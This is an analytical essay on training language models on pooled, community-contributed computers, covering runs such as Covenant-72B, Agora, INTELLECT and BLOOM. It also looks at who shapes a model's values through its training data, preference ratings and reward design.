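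In March 2026, Covenant-72B matched LLaMA-2 on some tests, almost three years after Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 was already ahead of LLaMA-2 at that time. Still, Covenant-72B was trained by strangers on a network that anyone could join without approval, and the result was a usable model with no obvious collapse in quality. Many researchers had doubted this was possible.

Epoch AI's analysis of INTELLECT-1 supports the view that pooling itself reduces a model's quality only moderately. Epoch used the model's published results to estimate a score of about 98 on its index of general capability. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained with a similar amount of computing at around the same time, had a similar score. INTELLECT-1 was weak mainly because little computing went into it.

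### What Agora and CrowdGPT add

The Agora run tested whether much smaller machines could take part. In 40 days, contributors' graphics cards and Pluralis's own machines trained Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens of text from web pages selected for educational value.

The rule of thumb gives $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP for this run, while Avraham and colleagues measured $3.1 \times 10^{22}$. Most of the difference comes from comparing each piece of text with earlier ones, which the rule leaves out. Even the higher figure is a little over a third of what the rule gives for LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest model in Meta's 2023 family. At Agora's pace, a run using as much computation as Grok 4's would take about 2,000 years.

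Avraham and colleagues wanted to show that the system worked rather than to make a leading model, so they judged Pluralis-8B by its training error instead of by exam-style tests. They compared it with a reference model trained on reliable machines in one place. The reference model's error was slightly lower, and the two error curves stayed close together, but the reference run stopped after 27,000 steps, while Pluralis-8B ran for 60,000. The reference model also used the same restrictions on its layers and the same partial averaging of weights, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines and connections but not any quality lost through these shortcuts, which made internet training possible.

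Agora also processed only 63 per cent as much text per unit of rated computing power as a cluster of H100 chips training a similar model. A pool like this therefore needs about 1.6 times as much rated computing power to work at the same speed.

Pluralis, a company with investors, probably supplied more than half of that hardware's computing power. In a stable period about a third of the way through the run, the two end stages, which Pluralis ran alone, accounted for 30 per cent of the pooled power. Pluralis also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were the same kind as its other machines, the company supplied about 56 per cent of the total, well below the 92 per cent in the early dashboard snapshot.

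CrowdGPT published Crowd-v1 before training it, so it had no results to compare at the time. Training the model on a trillion text tokens, as many as INTELLECT-1 used, would take about $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what Covenant-72B took. Its developers may learn how to run a public project, but the model is too small to show whether pooled computers can compete with large companies.

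### Why better methods may not close the gap

Adding machines to a pool does not add an equal amount of useful training. Epoch AI cites experiments with DiLoCo in which going from one node to eight had the same effect on quality as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost as much again, a run with 10,000 nodes would need

$$1.5^{\log_8 10{,}000} \approx 6$$

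times as much computing as a data centre for the same result. With the gap narrowing fourfold a year, that would delay the catch-up by about another 1.3 years. The calculation stretches a pattern seen in eight nodes to 10,000, so it is only a rough guide. Engineers could also reduce the penalty by grouping machines into fewer, larger nodes, although that favours contributors who own more hardware.

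Large companies can use the same methods. Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, and Epoch AI notes that it and Meta have both done significant research in this area. Both companies want to use older chips and keep a run going when machines fail. Companies already link their own sites for large runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

The Fair Observer opinion article *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) treats Google DeepMind's interest as a sign that the old objections to community-run training are weakening. That interest is at least as good a sign that the large companies will use these methods too.

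Better communication methods could still help pools more than companies, because a company with fast private links has less need to reduce its data traffic than a group of universities with ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to prefer their more efficient data centres to the open internet. However, these methods only make scattered chips more useful. They do not provide more chips, and the companies' largest advantage is the number of chips they have.

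Long thinks the pool has an advantage because large data centres can join a community run, while scattered home computers cannot help a company train its model in a data centre. If a pool offered good enough returns, companies might rent part of their capacity to it. This would make the pool larger, but it would also bring in the same few data-centre owners.

An article in Fair Observer compares the situation with IBM's mainframes, which lost their dominance to personal computers. But people bought personal computers because a small machine of their own was useful, not to combine them into something as powerful as a mainframe. The comparison therefore supports small models that run on a laptop better than it supports a pool trying to reach the frontier. The article also says that "thousands" of graphics processors trained Pluralis-8B, whereas Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor nodes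 over the whole run.

### Whether people would use the models

A model influences people only as far as they use it. If a pool trained an excellent AI tutor and ten schools adopted it, the companies would still shape what students learned in all the other schools. The companies will lose influence only if users leave their models, or could leave easily enough that the companies have to consider what they want.

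Long describes the market for general-purpose models as one in which the winner takes nearly everything, because users can switch easily and a better model tends to be better at every task. He argues that a pool therefore need not worry about high training costs, since the best model will attract enough users to repay them. But if users always choose the best model, they will not choose a pool's model trained with a thousandth as much computing, however much they like how it was made.

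The market may be less extreme than he suggests. People also choose models for their price, privacy or skill in one language, and many tasks do not need the most capable system. This gives weaker models a chance, but pools must also compete with open-weight models that companies give away. Fair Observer reports that Chinese laboratories top the download charts for such models and that, by some estimates, about 80 per cent of American AI start-ups build on them.

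Good evidence on the use of community-run models is scarce. CrowdGPT's page showed 712 downloads of Crowd-v1 in one month, when the model was still a file of random numbers. Some people presumably downloaded it to help with the training and others out of curiosity, but none could have relied on its answers. Download counts are a weak measure of use even for finished models, because one person may download the same file many times and a single copy on a company's server may answer millions of questions.

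A better test would be to count how many people regularly use a model and what they use it for, then compare the results with those for the frontier developers' products. Until there is evidence that many people choose pooled models, the claim that these models will weaken the companies remains a forecast. High benchmark scores are not enough evidence, because companies already release open models that score well and are free to download.

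### Who could gain without matching the frontier

Pooling may be more valuable to people who cannot afford large-scale training. Suppose a university owned one machine with eight B200 chips, the minimum expected of each Covenant-72B participant. At the per-machine speed of that run, the university would have needed about three and a half years to process the same text alone. Seventeen such machines could do it in under three months. Each owner would have to accept a shared recipe, but would help create a model that none of them could realistically have trained alone.

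Smaller firms and research groups could also pool machines for specialised work. Fair Observer names biology, materials science and mathematics as fields where expertise and suitable data may matter more than having the largest computer, and it expects open communities to win there. This is plausible, though the article gives no example of a pooled model that has beaten a company's in these fields. Long suggests starting with modest projects, such as voice or image models, to attract enough contributors for a larger run. Many groups would start such work from a company's base model, which already reflects that company's choices.

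Governments of smaller countries might also gain. Long expects the rising cost of training to leave them using models developed elsewhere, with little influence over how those models behave. By contributing computers to a pool, they could own part of a model and help make decisions about it without building an entire AI industry at home. Their influence would depend on the pool's rules and how much they contributed.

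People who use open models could benefit from a working pool even if they never lend it a computer, because it would give them another source if companies stopped releasing theirs. Companies now release some strong models for free, but they may stop. Long sees these releases as a way for companies that are behind to attract users, and expects those companies to charge eventually. Fair Observer notes that the Chinese company Alibaba has released three closed models in a row and that Meta is moving towards a mix of open and closed releases.

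Epoch AI likewise thinks that community runs could lead to larger open models that trail the frontier, as long as the networks keep publishing their weights. Pluralis is working towards models whose weights can't be extracted, so the payments that might attract a frontier-sized pool would depend on withholding the weights from users who want open models.

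## Who chooses the training data and the design of the model

A pool of computers that lags behind the leading AI developers can still train a useful model, but whether the model suits a particular school, language or country depends on its training text. Contributors don't pass their views on to the model when their computers correctly process randomly assigned text. To influence the model's views during pretraining, they need a say in the choice of text or the model's design.

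### How the text shapes a model

In pretraining, a model comes to match the odds in its text. Suppose it has to continue the words "Oligopolies are usually". In a share $q$ of the passages that begin this way, the writer goes on to criticise oligopolies, and in the rest the writer defends them. If the model gives the critical continuation a probability $p$, its average error is

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

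which is smallest when $p = q$. Whoever sets the mix also sets $q$. Take 1,000 web pages, of which 20 per cent are critical, and 200 textbook passages, of which 80 per cent are. Together they give $q = 360/1{,}200$, or 30 per cent. Counting every textbook passage twice raises it to $520/1{,}400$, or 37 per cent, though nobody has written or deleted a sentence. Real models are less mechanical, because they also respond to context, and post-training can change which answer comes out.

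The effect of training data on a model's skills is easier to measure than its effect on values. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model on different kinds of text for *FlexOlmo*, a project led by the American research institute Ai2. Training on mathematical text raised the average score on two mathematics tests from 8.1 to 50.4. Training on computer code raised the programming score from 1.0 to 22.4 but lowered the score on the MMLU exam questions from 57.0 to 30.0.

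Developers can also bias a training dataset unintentionally. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes a block list meant to remove pornography that also removed text by and about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. Another team treated links from Reddit as a sign of quality, and models trained on the resulting data favoured US-centred views.

### How volunteers chose BLOOM's languages

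BLOOM's makers wanted people to make more of these choices deliberately. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) traces the project to talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and representatives of the two bodies behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. They soon set the goal of building a very large language model, with roughly 100 billion weights. The volunteers who joined later still had a great deal to decide, but the founders had already chosen the kind of model, its rough size and the computer.

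More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could identify 365 who contributed directly to the published results. The participants lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. According to the model's documentation, reprinted in *Stronger Together* (2023), they were all volunteers or had an agreement with their employer. They formed 30 working groups on topics such as data, model design, evaluation and law. Before deciding a question, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise.

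The participants also wrote an ethical charter, which committed the project to inclusion, openness and responsibility. They adopted the latest version through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for ethical debates but allowed less discussion of individual points.

The project first chose eight of the most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, it expanded the selection from Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and from Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. After that, any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to select the sources and guide the processing. The final list of 46 languages includes Basque and Catalan but not German, Russian or Japanese. The selection seems to have depended on who was willing to do the work as well as on the number of speakers.

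Volunteers found 252 sources, many of them at events organised with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Fluent speakers set the thresholds for filtering out spam and garbled text in their own language. The project also asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to use their text.

A say over which languages to include did not produce equal amounts of text, as these figures from Le Scao and colleagues show:

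| Part of BLOOM's text | Gigabytes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 | 30% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261 | 16% |
| French | 208 | 13% |
| Spanish | 175 | 11% |
| Programming languages | 175 | 11% |
| Bengali | 18.6 | 1.2% |
| All 21 Niger-Congo languages | 0.4 | 0.03% |

Chitumbuka, a language of south-eastern Africa, had 170 kilobytes of text, about as much as a short novella. Its speakers could get it onto the list of languages, but that is too little text for a model to learn a language well.

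Time also limited what volunteers could influence. The supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so groups had to work in parallel on questions they should have answered in sequence. To get enough text, the project took 38 per cent of it from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages. The modelling groups tested designs on smaller models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights. They ruled out one promising type, the mixture of experts, for lack of suitable software.

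When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often stepped in with its own staff and resources. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have accomplished as much without this help, which included one full-time and one part-time manager. The closing survey is weak evidence because only 24 people answered it, but most of those who suggested changes wanted more steering, earlier entry and more funding. Some also disliked the dominance of English. BLOOM's volunteers had far more say than people who lend a graphics card. They gained it through skilled, mostly unpaid work within a plan that a company and two public bodies had started.

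### A model for Bengali

*Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* describes a volunteer run with a narrower aim, to train a model for a single language, Bengali. Bengali has more than 230 million native speakers but had few language models of its own. From 12 to 21 May 2021, 30 Bengali-speaking volunteers and 10 people from one of the organisers' institutions trained the model, sahajBERT, on 91 devices, and the organisers added 16 rented machines. Training took eight days. A conventional machine with eight data-centre chips would have needed 1.8 times as long.

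The organisers picked the language, the type of model and the text, which came from Wikipedia and OSCAR. They counted Wikipedia twice, like the textbook passages in the example above. The Bengali speakers' checks of the software mattered because the standard version strips accents from letters. As Hugging Face's *Deep Learning over the Internet* explains, those marks carry information about vowels in Bengali, so the team kept them. The participants chose the model's name in a poll.

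The organisers compared sahajBERT with XLM-R Large, a model for 100 languages with about 30 times as many weights. XLM-R scored 96.5 out of 100 on recognising the names of people, places and organisations, and sahajBERT scored 95.5. But sahajBERT sorted 92.0 per cent of news articles into the right topic, compared with 90.1 per cent for XLM-R. IndicBERT, a smaller model for 12 languages, scored 92.5 on names and 74.5 per cent on topics.

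Bengali speakers chose to help build a better model for their language, and they succeeded, though others had picked Bengali for the experiment. This is the clearest case of a community gaining a capability through pooled computers. We can learn little from it about values, because sahajBERT analyses text and does not write answers.

The volunteers then trained a version four times as large, which scored 96.6 and 92.9. According to Long, that run took 22 days, compared with more than three months on the conventional machine. Several of the organisers, including Lucile Saulnier and Yacine Jernite, also worked on BLOOM, which used nearly three times as much Bengali text. Hugging Face concluded that any language community could now train its own models. Organisers of the best-known pooled runs since then have focused on size instead, and none of the three runs discussed next was meant to serve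 a particular language community.

### Runs that pool only computers

For Covenant-72B, the company's team took almost all the text from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. For the last 14 billion tokens, it mixed in other material, including 15 per cent code and 13 per cent mathematics. That code came to about 2 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of the run, although ordinary web pages also contain some code. The team also chose the number of layers and the vocabulary.

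Participants who trained on their own text risked losing their rewards. Lidin and colleagues explain that the validator tested some participants' updates on two samples, one from the participant's assigned text and one from other text. An update that improved the model more on the other text received a negative score. The test was meant to catch people who copied someone else's work, but it also enforced the team's choice of data, since a Bengali speaker who trained on Bengali novels instead of the assigned text would have looked like a cheat too.

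Agora gave its contributors even less chance to intervene. Pluralis chose FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages filtered for educational value, and so adopted its makers' idea of what counts as educational. The Authorizer checked each contributor's software before giving the machine part of a model that Pluralis had already designed. Approved participants in INTELLECT-1 similarly joined a run whose design and schedule Prime Intellect's team had set.

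A coordinator has good reasons to settle the training data and model design in advance. Strangers who had to agree on every data source might never start training, and the decisions behind BLOOM took well over a year and required paid managers. A validator also has to know which text a participant should have used. The coordinator can still consult contributors before a run, as BigScience did with its volunteers.

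Contributors can still choose which run to join, and a group that dislikes all of them can start its own. Pluralis has published Agora's code, and Avraham and colleagues say its two basic programs are enough to train a model. The first computes a slice of the model, and the second supplies the training text and needs no graphics chip. A group that ran the second program itself could choose all the text, provided it could attract enough machines.

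### Training on data that never leaves its owner

A coordinator can't easily replace the data that a newspaper or hospital holds. Nobody else has the newspaper's archive, whereas the coordinator can swap one graphics chip for another of the same type.

Federated learning is the established way to use such data without collecting it. It works in rounds, much like DiLoCo. Each owner trains a copy of the current model on private data and sends only the changes to the weights to a central server, which averages them. But each owner chooses what data to train on, so their updates can change the weights in conflicting ways.

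An owner can decline to join, or can leave later, but cannot easily remove what the model has already learned from their data, because averaging mixes everyone's changes into the same weights and each later round builds on the result. The changes can also reveal something about the private data. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding noise, calibrated to limit how much any single record affects the result. According to Shi and colleagues, federated learning has remained rare for language models because synchronizing all the owners takes a lot of resources and the finished models perform worse.

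### Adding and withdrawing data in FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo keeps each owner's contribution in a separate part of the model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates a token to those around it, and a feedforward network, which then processes each token separately. FlexOlmo gives every data owner a set of feedforward networks, known as an expert. The procedure goes as follows:

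1. The coordinator trains a model on public text and gives each owner a copy. Ai2's had 7 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens.
2. The owner duplicates the feedforward networks. The duplicate will become the owner's expert, and the owner freezes everything else.
3. The owner trains the expert on private text alongside the frozen public networks. Since every owner trains next to the same public model, the experts work together later even though the owners never exchange data.
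4. The owner also prepares a list of numbers, $\mathbf{r}_i$, that represents the kind of text the expert suits. It starts as an average over sample documents and improves during training.
5. The owner hands over the expert and this list, and keeps the text.
6. The coordinator places the experts side by side. A component called the router then decides which of them process each token.

If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, the router gives owner $i$'s expert the score

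$$s_i = \mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$$

where $b_i$ is a small handicap, because the experts have never competed with one another in training. The layer runs the highest-scoring experts, four in the full model, and adds up their results, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

An owner withdraws by having the coordinator delete the expert and its list of numbers. Nobody needs to retrain the model, because the other experts never learned from that owner's text. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. A newspaper could therefore agree to a one-year licence, or allow its expert in a school's tutor but not in a rival's news service. This works only while the coordinator controls the copies, because people who have downloaded a published expert can keep it.

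### What separate training costs

Shi and colleagues measured the loss in quality with four sets of text: public web pages, mathematics, educational documents and code. These are average scores over 24 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| Best earlier method of merging separately trained models | 43.4 |
| All data in one place, same computing as FlexOlmo | 46.3 |
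| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| All data in one place, twice the computing | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo scored slightly higher than a model trained in the ordinary way with the same amount of computing, but that was only enough to train the ordinary model on half the data. An ordinary model trained on all of the data scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo. The largest gap was in programming, where it scored 27.0 and FlexOlmo scored 17.3. Still, owners lose far less quality by joining than by leaving their data out. With all eight data sets, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4, which is 24 per cent higher than the public model's 42.4. The paper's summary gives the average improvement as 41 per cent, which is more than either pair of averages implies.

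The combined model also takes more compute to run. It uses 20 billion of its 37 billion weights for each token, compared with 7 billion for the public model.

Some private text can leak through the expert. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, prompted each model with the opening of each document, and generated ten continuations. An ordinary model, made by training the public model further on the mathematics set, reproduced 1.6 per cent of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert and 0.1 per cent for a model not trained on the set. A publisher might accept that risk, but a hospital probably would not, and Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive records.

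These experiments also involved no real data owners. The researchers assembled the "closed" sets themselves, largely from public sources, and trained all the experts. It is unknown whether newspapers or hospitals would train experts on their own data. The cost looks manageable for a large institution. Ai2 trained its public model on 512 H100 chips for three days, and trained each expert on one twentieth as much text. Training an expert would therefore probably take about ten days on a machine with eight such chips, or somewhat longer because two sets of feedforward networks run at once.

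An owner's power is also limited. The coordinator still trains the public model and decides which experts to include, and the router may seldom use an expert outside its subject. The owner also might not represent the people in the data. For example, a hospital can withdraw its expert, but a patient who objects has to persuade the hospital to do it.

### Whether smaller countries would gain a say

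The runs so far offer little support for Long's claim that smaller countries could gain a say in a model's design by contributing computers. In both Covenant-72B and Agora, the recipe was already complete when contributors added their computers. To gain that say, a government would need a pool with different rules.

Even then, a country's share might be small, because Long wants ownership to follow the amount of computing supplied. A country that ran one of the 17 nodes in an average Covenant-72B round would hold about 6 per cent, but the same machine would earn it almost no share in a pool of frontier size. Long also expects contributors to favour the models with the highest expected returns. They would then have little reason to vote for extra text in Romansh, a Swiss national language with only tens of thousands of speakers.

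Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. They trained it on a public supercomputer and included text in Romansh and Swiss German in the training data. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about 13 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. The Swiss institutions did not need other contributors' consent for any decision about how to build the model.

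Until a pool reaches the frontier and gives its contributors binding votes, a country that can afford a public supercomputer gets more say by training its own model, or by sharing one with its neighbours. Long could reply that Apertus is still roughly a hundred times smaller than a 2025 frontier run, and that a small vote on a leading model may be worth more than full control of a weaker one. That would be a strong argument if such a pool existed.

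Many countries can't afford that, and for them contributing people and text looks more promising than contributing computers. BigScience let three fluent speakers add a language without supplying any chips. The Bengali volunteers mostly used free cloud services and their own machines. A national library could also train an expert on its archive and withdraw it if the partnership went badly. Kryś and colleagues note that such data doesn't have to cross a border, which could make it easier for governments to cooperate. The library would still be building on someone else's public model, and a language with very little written text would need people to record and write more of it first.

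## Who teaches the model its values after pretraining

A library that supplies text can affect what a model knows about a language, but the model learns how to answer people mostly in post-training. Post-training can also change what the model can do. Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-1's score on a school arithmetic test rose from 8.1 to 38.6 after post-training.

Developers often combine the three methods of post-training, but different people decide what counts as a good answer in each.

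### Imitating written answers

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, much as it predicted web pages in pretraining. If most of the example answers about economics present both sides, the model will tend to present both sides too. The people who write the answers therefore influence the model, as do the people who write their guidelines and choose which answers to keep.

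The coordinator's team, Lidin and colleagues, chose the data for training Covenant-72B after pretraining. They combined open collections of conversations with material on subjects such as programming and mathematics. They kept only conversations with at least two messages and left out examples in which a model reasons at length before answering.

The examples used to train a model after pretraining are often written by another model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Prime Intellect model of the same name, with 106 billion weights. Its two main sources of examples contained reasoning generated by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's decisions about R1 therefore influenced INTELLECT-3, although DeepSeek had no part in the project.

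OpenAssistant, the volunteer project from 2023, had people write the examples instead. More than 13,500 volunteers produced and rated about 161,000 messages in 35 languages. Models trained on these messages did better on standard tests than their base models. But nearly nine in ten of the volunteers who answered the project's survey were men, and the median age of respondents was 26. Some volunteers also wrote far more than others. A model trained on their conversations learns what young men interested in AI consider a good answer, within guidelines that the organisers wrote.

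### Learning from comparisons

Judging an answer is quicker than writing one, so developers also show raters two or more answers to the same question and ask which is best. They then need a way to turn these choices into numbers that training can use. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each answer a score, called a reward, and assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

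$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. Suppose a student asks whether oligopolies are bad. Answer A criticises them and answer B defends them, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A. The rewards that fit these choices differ by

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

Training then makes high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off between the two multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. Developers might set $\beta$ to 0.1. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before, the odds become

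$$e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58 \text{ to } 1$$

and the model gives answer A about 98 per cent of the time. A 60 per cent majority among the raters has become near-unanimity in the model. Recruiting a million raters instead of a hundred would not change this if they still split 60 to 40.

The weight of the penalty makes a great difference. This table shows how often the trained model gives answer A, again starting from equal odds:

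| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

With $\beta = 1$, the model reproduces the raters' split exactly. Engineers usually choose $\beta$ for stable training and good average quality, so they may decide how the model treats a minority view without having considered that effect.

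The result also depends on how the model behaved before this training. If a base model gives answer A only 1 per cent of the time, the same ratings and the same penalty of 0.1 raise that to 37 per cent. The model still usually gives B, even though most of the raters wanted A, because the company that made the base model left it with a strong tendency to give B.

These figures assume that training runs to completion on a single question. In practice, developers stop earlier and train on many questions at once, so what the model learns from one question affects its answers to others. The real effect may therefore be weaker or stronger, but adding raters does not by itself protect a minority.

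### Other ways to combine judgments

Social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into a decision, offers other rules. Suppose the student could also receive answer C, which explains the case for and against oligopolies. The 60 per cent who like A best and the 40 per cent who like B best all rank C second and the other group's favourite last. Everyone finds C acceptable but not their last choice.

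| Rule | What the model answers |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry rewards, β = 0.1, equal starting odds | A 93%, C 6%, B under 1% |
| Use the favourite of a randomly drawn rater | A 60%, B 40% |
| Approval voting (most people find it acceptable) | C |
| Maximin (best for whoever likes the result least) | C |

Each rule has a drawback. Drawing a rater at random gives a minority its proportional share, but two students in the same class could receive opposite answers. Approval voting favours answers that few people object to, which may be vague or wrong. Maximin gives a small group strong influence, even when it objects to an accurate answer about vaccines. A developer could also train separate versions for different users, which avoids the need for a common answer but lets people hear only what they already believe.

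To use most of these rules, a developer has to know how a group of people judged the same answers. Most collections have only one rater for each question, so the developer cannot tell whether a group would have split 60 to 40 or 95 to 5.

### Who has done the rating

Anthropic tried a more deliberate form of public input in 2023. It normally trains its model Claude partly on comparisons a model makes using written principles, called a constitution. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals.

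They used Polis, software that groups participants by how they vote. It can rank statements by multiplying the shares that agree in each group, so a statement needs support across groups to score well, however large one group is. For example, if two groups make up 60 and 40 per cent of participants, a statement supported by 90 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller has 62 per cent support overall but scores only 0.18. A statement that 60 per cent of each group supports has slightly less support overall but scores 0.36, twice as high.

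About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public list put more weight on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a model on each list and found that the one trained on the public list showed less social bias in nine categories and performed similarly in language and mathematics. The public's input therefore had a modest effect on the model's behaviour. The participants came from one country, and Anthropic's researchers still decided which proposals to merge or leave out and how to turn them into principles.

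Later projects collected more judgments from more places. PRISM (2024) recorded what 1,500 people thought of answers from 21 language models. Meta's Community Alignment dataset followed in 2025. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare both with HH, a collection that Anthropic published in 2022:

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
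| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 | 2,215 |
| Raters per question | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 questions |

The 115 people who labeled the HH dataset made nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average. Developers have used the dataset widely, so the preferences of this small group may have affected many models.

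Community Alignment's raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Meta hired them through a data-labelling platform and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They rated answers to preset questions and to questions of their own, and explained 44 per cent of their choices in writing. Paying people makes it easier to balance a sample than relying on volunteers, but people who work for labelling platforms are an unusual group. Even the balanced samples match the population only on age, gender and ethnicity, and the five countries leave out most of the world.

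### Raters can choose only from the answers they see

Zhang's team also found a problem that better recruitment cannot solve. They began with a separate survey of 15,000 people, chosen to represent the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four answers to each. The team had written or edited three of the four to reflect different values. Some answers leaned towards religion and tradition, others towards reason and social change. They also ranged from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing individual freedom.

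People's preferences varied widely in every country studied. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards reason, social change and individual freedom. By the researchers' measure, the models' answers covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. They leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards tradition and security.

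This matters because developers usually get the answers that people compare from such models. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement and would like it to mention their faith. If none of the four answers they are shown does so, their choice cannot teach the model that preference. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included an answer reflecting traditional values. When they asked the model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60 per cent.

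They then trained two of Meta's Llama models on PRISM's questions to see what difference this makes. A judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced the raters and always picked the answer closest to a chosen value, such as tradition. Training on ordinary answers hardly moved the models towards that value, even when the answers came from PRISM's 21 models. After training on deliberately varied answers, the models' replies beat those of the original models in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

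The same judge picked the training answers and marked the results, so the models may partly have learned its quirks. But it had the same role in every version of the experiment, so it probably doesn't explain why varied answers worked so much better. The result means that whoever writes or generates the candidate answers limits what the raters can teach. An organiser could recruit a perfectly representative panel and still get a model that reflects the values of an earlier model.

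### Rewarding success at tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program can score the model's attempts by checking the solution to an equation or running a piece of code. Training depends on how each attempt's score compares with the others at the same task. If the model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns almost nothing.

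The people who choose the tasks and write the scoring program decide what the model practises. In 2025, Prime Intellect and a group of contributors used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Contributors' machines generated the attempts over about two weeks, while a cluster the company trusted adjusted the weights. According to the paper *INTELLECT-2*, generating attempts took about 4.5 times as much computing as adjusting the weights, so contributors' machines did roughly four fifths of the computing.

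Contributors had no say in what the model learned. The software assigned tasks to each machine by a fixed rule, so its owner could not pick them. Prime Intellect had chosen the 285,000 tasks; 259,000 were mathematics problems and the rest were programming problems. It used one of DeepSeek's smaller models to filter out problems that were too easy or too hard.

The company also wrote the scoring. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, with no credit for code that passed only some of its tests. The team wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks, so it requested a length for each answer and deducted 0.0003 points for every text token above or below it:

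$$\text{reward} = \text{task score} - 0.0003 \times |\text{requested length} - \text{actual length}|$$

A correct answer that missed the requested length by 2,000 tokens scored only 0.4, and one that missed it by more than 3,333 scored less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. A small number in the scoring formula set how much correctness counted relative to following the length instruction. This had little effect because training stopped before the model had learned to keep to the requested length.

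### Whether INTELLECT-2 improved on its base model

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had already trained to reason. The project's own tests show small differences between the two:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Competition mathematics, AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Programming, LiveCodeBench | 66.1 | 67.8 |
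| Science, GPQA-Diamond | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| Following instructions, IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gain of 2.2 points amounts to less than one question. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine smaller models on this test and two others, and found that scores could vary by 5 to 15 points when only the random numbers used to generate answers changed. Larger models' scores may vary less, but a 2.2-point gain is weak evidence of improvement.

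Kryś and colleagues write that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than QwQ-32B. They don't know whether the cause is community-run training or wider problems with reinforcement learning. The wider problems are a plausible explanation. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several models that had been through reinforcement learning after an earlier round of reasoning training, and most showed no significant gain from it. Prime Intellect's team likewise found it hard to improve a model that had already been through so much reinforcement learning.

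In the community set-up, contributors' machines work with slightly outdated weights, which could make training worse. The team tested this beforehand on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and training went equally well when the attempts came from weights up to four steps old. The delay is therefore unlikely to have hurt training, although its effect might be different in a much larger model.

The drop in following instructions is also small, but the team thinks it probably happened because the model practised only mathematics and programming. If so, the choice of tasks affected the model's general behaviour as well as its skills.

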